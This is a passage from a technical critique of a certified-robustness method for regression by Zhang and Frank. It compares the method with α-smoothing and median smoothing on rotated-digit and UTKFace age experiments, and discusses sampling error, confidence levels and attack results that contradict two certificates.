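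Most predictions stayed accurate despite the heavy noise. At a radius of 0.15, 95% of the images were both certified and within 10° of the true angle, compared with 39% for α-smoothing.

α-smoothing certified nothing at all when σ was 0.5 or more. It needs slightly more than half of the noisy outputs to fall within 10° of the centre, which fails for normally distributed outputs once their standard deviation passes about 15°. Percentile limits have no such cut-off. At σ = 0.75 and a standard deviation of 15°, they would give a radius of 0.5 before sampling error. They would stay above 0.210 until the standard deviation reached about 36°. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the new certificate would beat median smoothing with its own percentile limits.

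Zhang and Frank did not test those limits, perhaps because they misunderstood the method from Chiang and colleagues. The percentile theorem requires neither discrete outputs nor rescaling. Yet Zhang and Frank describe the method as dividing the output into discrete values, and Rekavandi and colleagues write that it relies on rescaling a classifier's output and so restricts the choice of model.

### Ages from photographs

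The other comparison used 100 faces from the UTKFace dataset, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with 5,000 noisy copies of each face and an allowed shift of 6 years. At σ = 0.75, the highest noise level tried, the mean radius was 2.152 for the new certificate and 0.817 for α-smoothing.

At this level, the noise shifts a typical colour value by 191 of the 255 grey levels, yet the estimated ages barely vary. Without the gradient, the mean radius was 1.651. For a face with that radius, the measured standard deviation of the noisy predictions must have been under one year. A network that predicts almost the same age regardless of the noise may be using little information from the face, and choosing σ by the certified radius favours such networks. Zhang and Frank report the accuracy of the smoothed ages only in an appendix.

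α-smoothing gave 59 of the 100 faces a radius of zero. Scattered predictions cannot explain most of these zeros. The new certificate was larger on 76 faces, by 1.83 on average, so it must have given large radii to most of the 59. The likelier cause is the centre of the accepted region. If the base model estimates 60 for a clean photograph and about 45 for every noisy copy, the smoothed prediction is stable, but it lies outside a region of 54 to 66. The new certificate guarantees that the answer stays near 45, while α-smoothing correctly finds that it is not near 60. Much of the gap in mean radius therefore probably reflects this difference in what the methods promise.

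The new certificates may also have been looser than necessary. The method assumes outputs between −M and M. Zhang and Frank set M to 116 for ages from 0 to 116, so the assumed range also includes negative ages. Subtracting 58 from every age first would have halved that range.

### Confidence levels and sampling error

Both methods used a "success probability" of 0.9, but the term means different things. For α-smoothing, it is the probability that a smoothed prediction lands in the accepted region. One prediction in ten may therefore fall outside even when the certificate is correct, and the estimate of p_A has a separate confidence level. For Zhang and Frank, 0.9 is the confidence that the certificate is correct, and if it is, the true average always stays within the limit. This difference affects what a user may conclude from the radii but hardly changes their size, since P = 0.9 reduces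 the α-smoothing radius by only about 0.05σ with 5,000 copies and α = 0.49.

A more serious problem is that the confidence intervals for the variance and gradient are asymptotic: they reach their stated confidence only as the number of samples grows without limit, whereas the order-statistic limits for percentiles are valid for any number of samples. Zhang and Frank acknowledge this weakness and, based on one MNIST image, describe the approximation as highly accurate from 10,000 samples, but the age experiment used 5,000.

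The approximation is not good enough for the ages. Suppose all 5,000 noisy predictions for a face are 58, the middle of the range. At 90% confidence, up to 0.046% of all possible copies could still give 116. A perturbation of length 1.54 could raise that share to 10.4%, which would raise the average by 6 years. No method that uses only these outputs and the range can therefore certify the average beyond 1.54 with 90% confidence, and the limit is lower for any other average. Both reported means, 1.651 and 2.152, exceed 1.54. Exact limits from 5,000 copies can certify the median up to 2.43 if every noisy prediction lies within 6 years of it.

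Zhang and Frank also attacked their smoothed digit model at σ = 0.5. For 18 of the 100 images, they found no perturbation up to length 5 that moved the prediction by more than 10°. For the other 82, the shortest successful perturbation was on average 3.4 times the certified radius. But in two cases this perturbation was shorter than the certified radius, once only 0.39 times as long, so those certificates appear to be wrong.

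Zhang and Frank attribute the two failures to sampling error and note that 2% is below the 5% that their confidence level allows. That comparison is too favorable, because an attack finds only some of the perturbations that break a certificate, so the true number of failures may be higher. But the attack also estimates the smoothed prediction from samples, so one or both of the failures it found may not be real.
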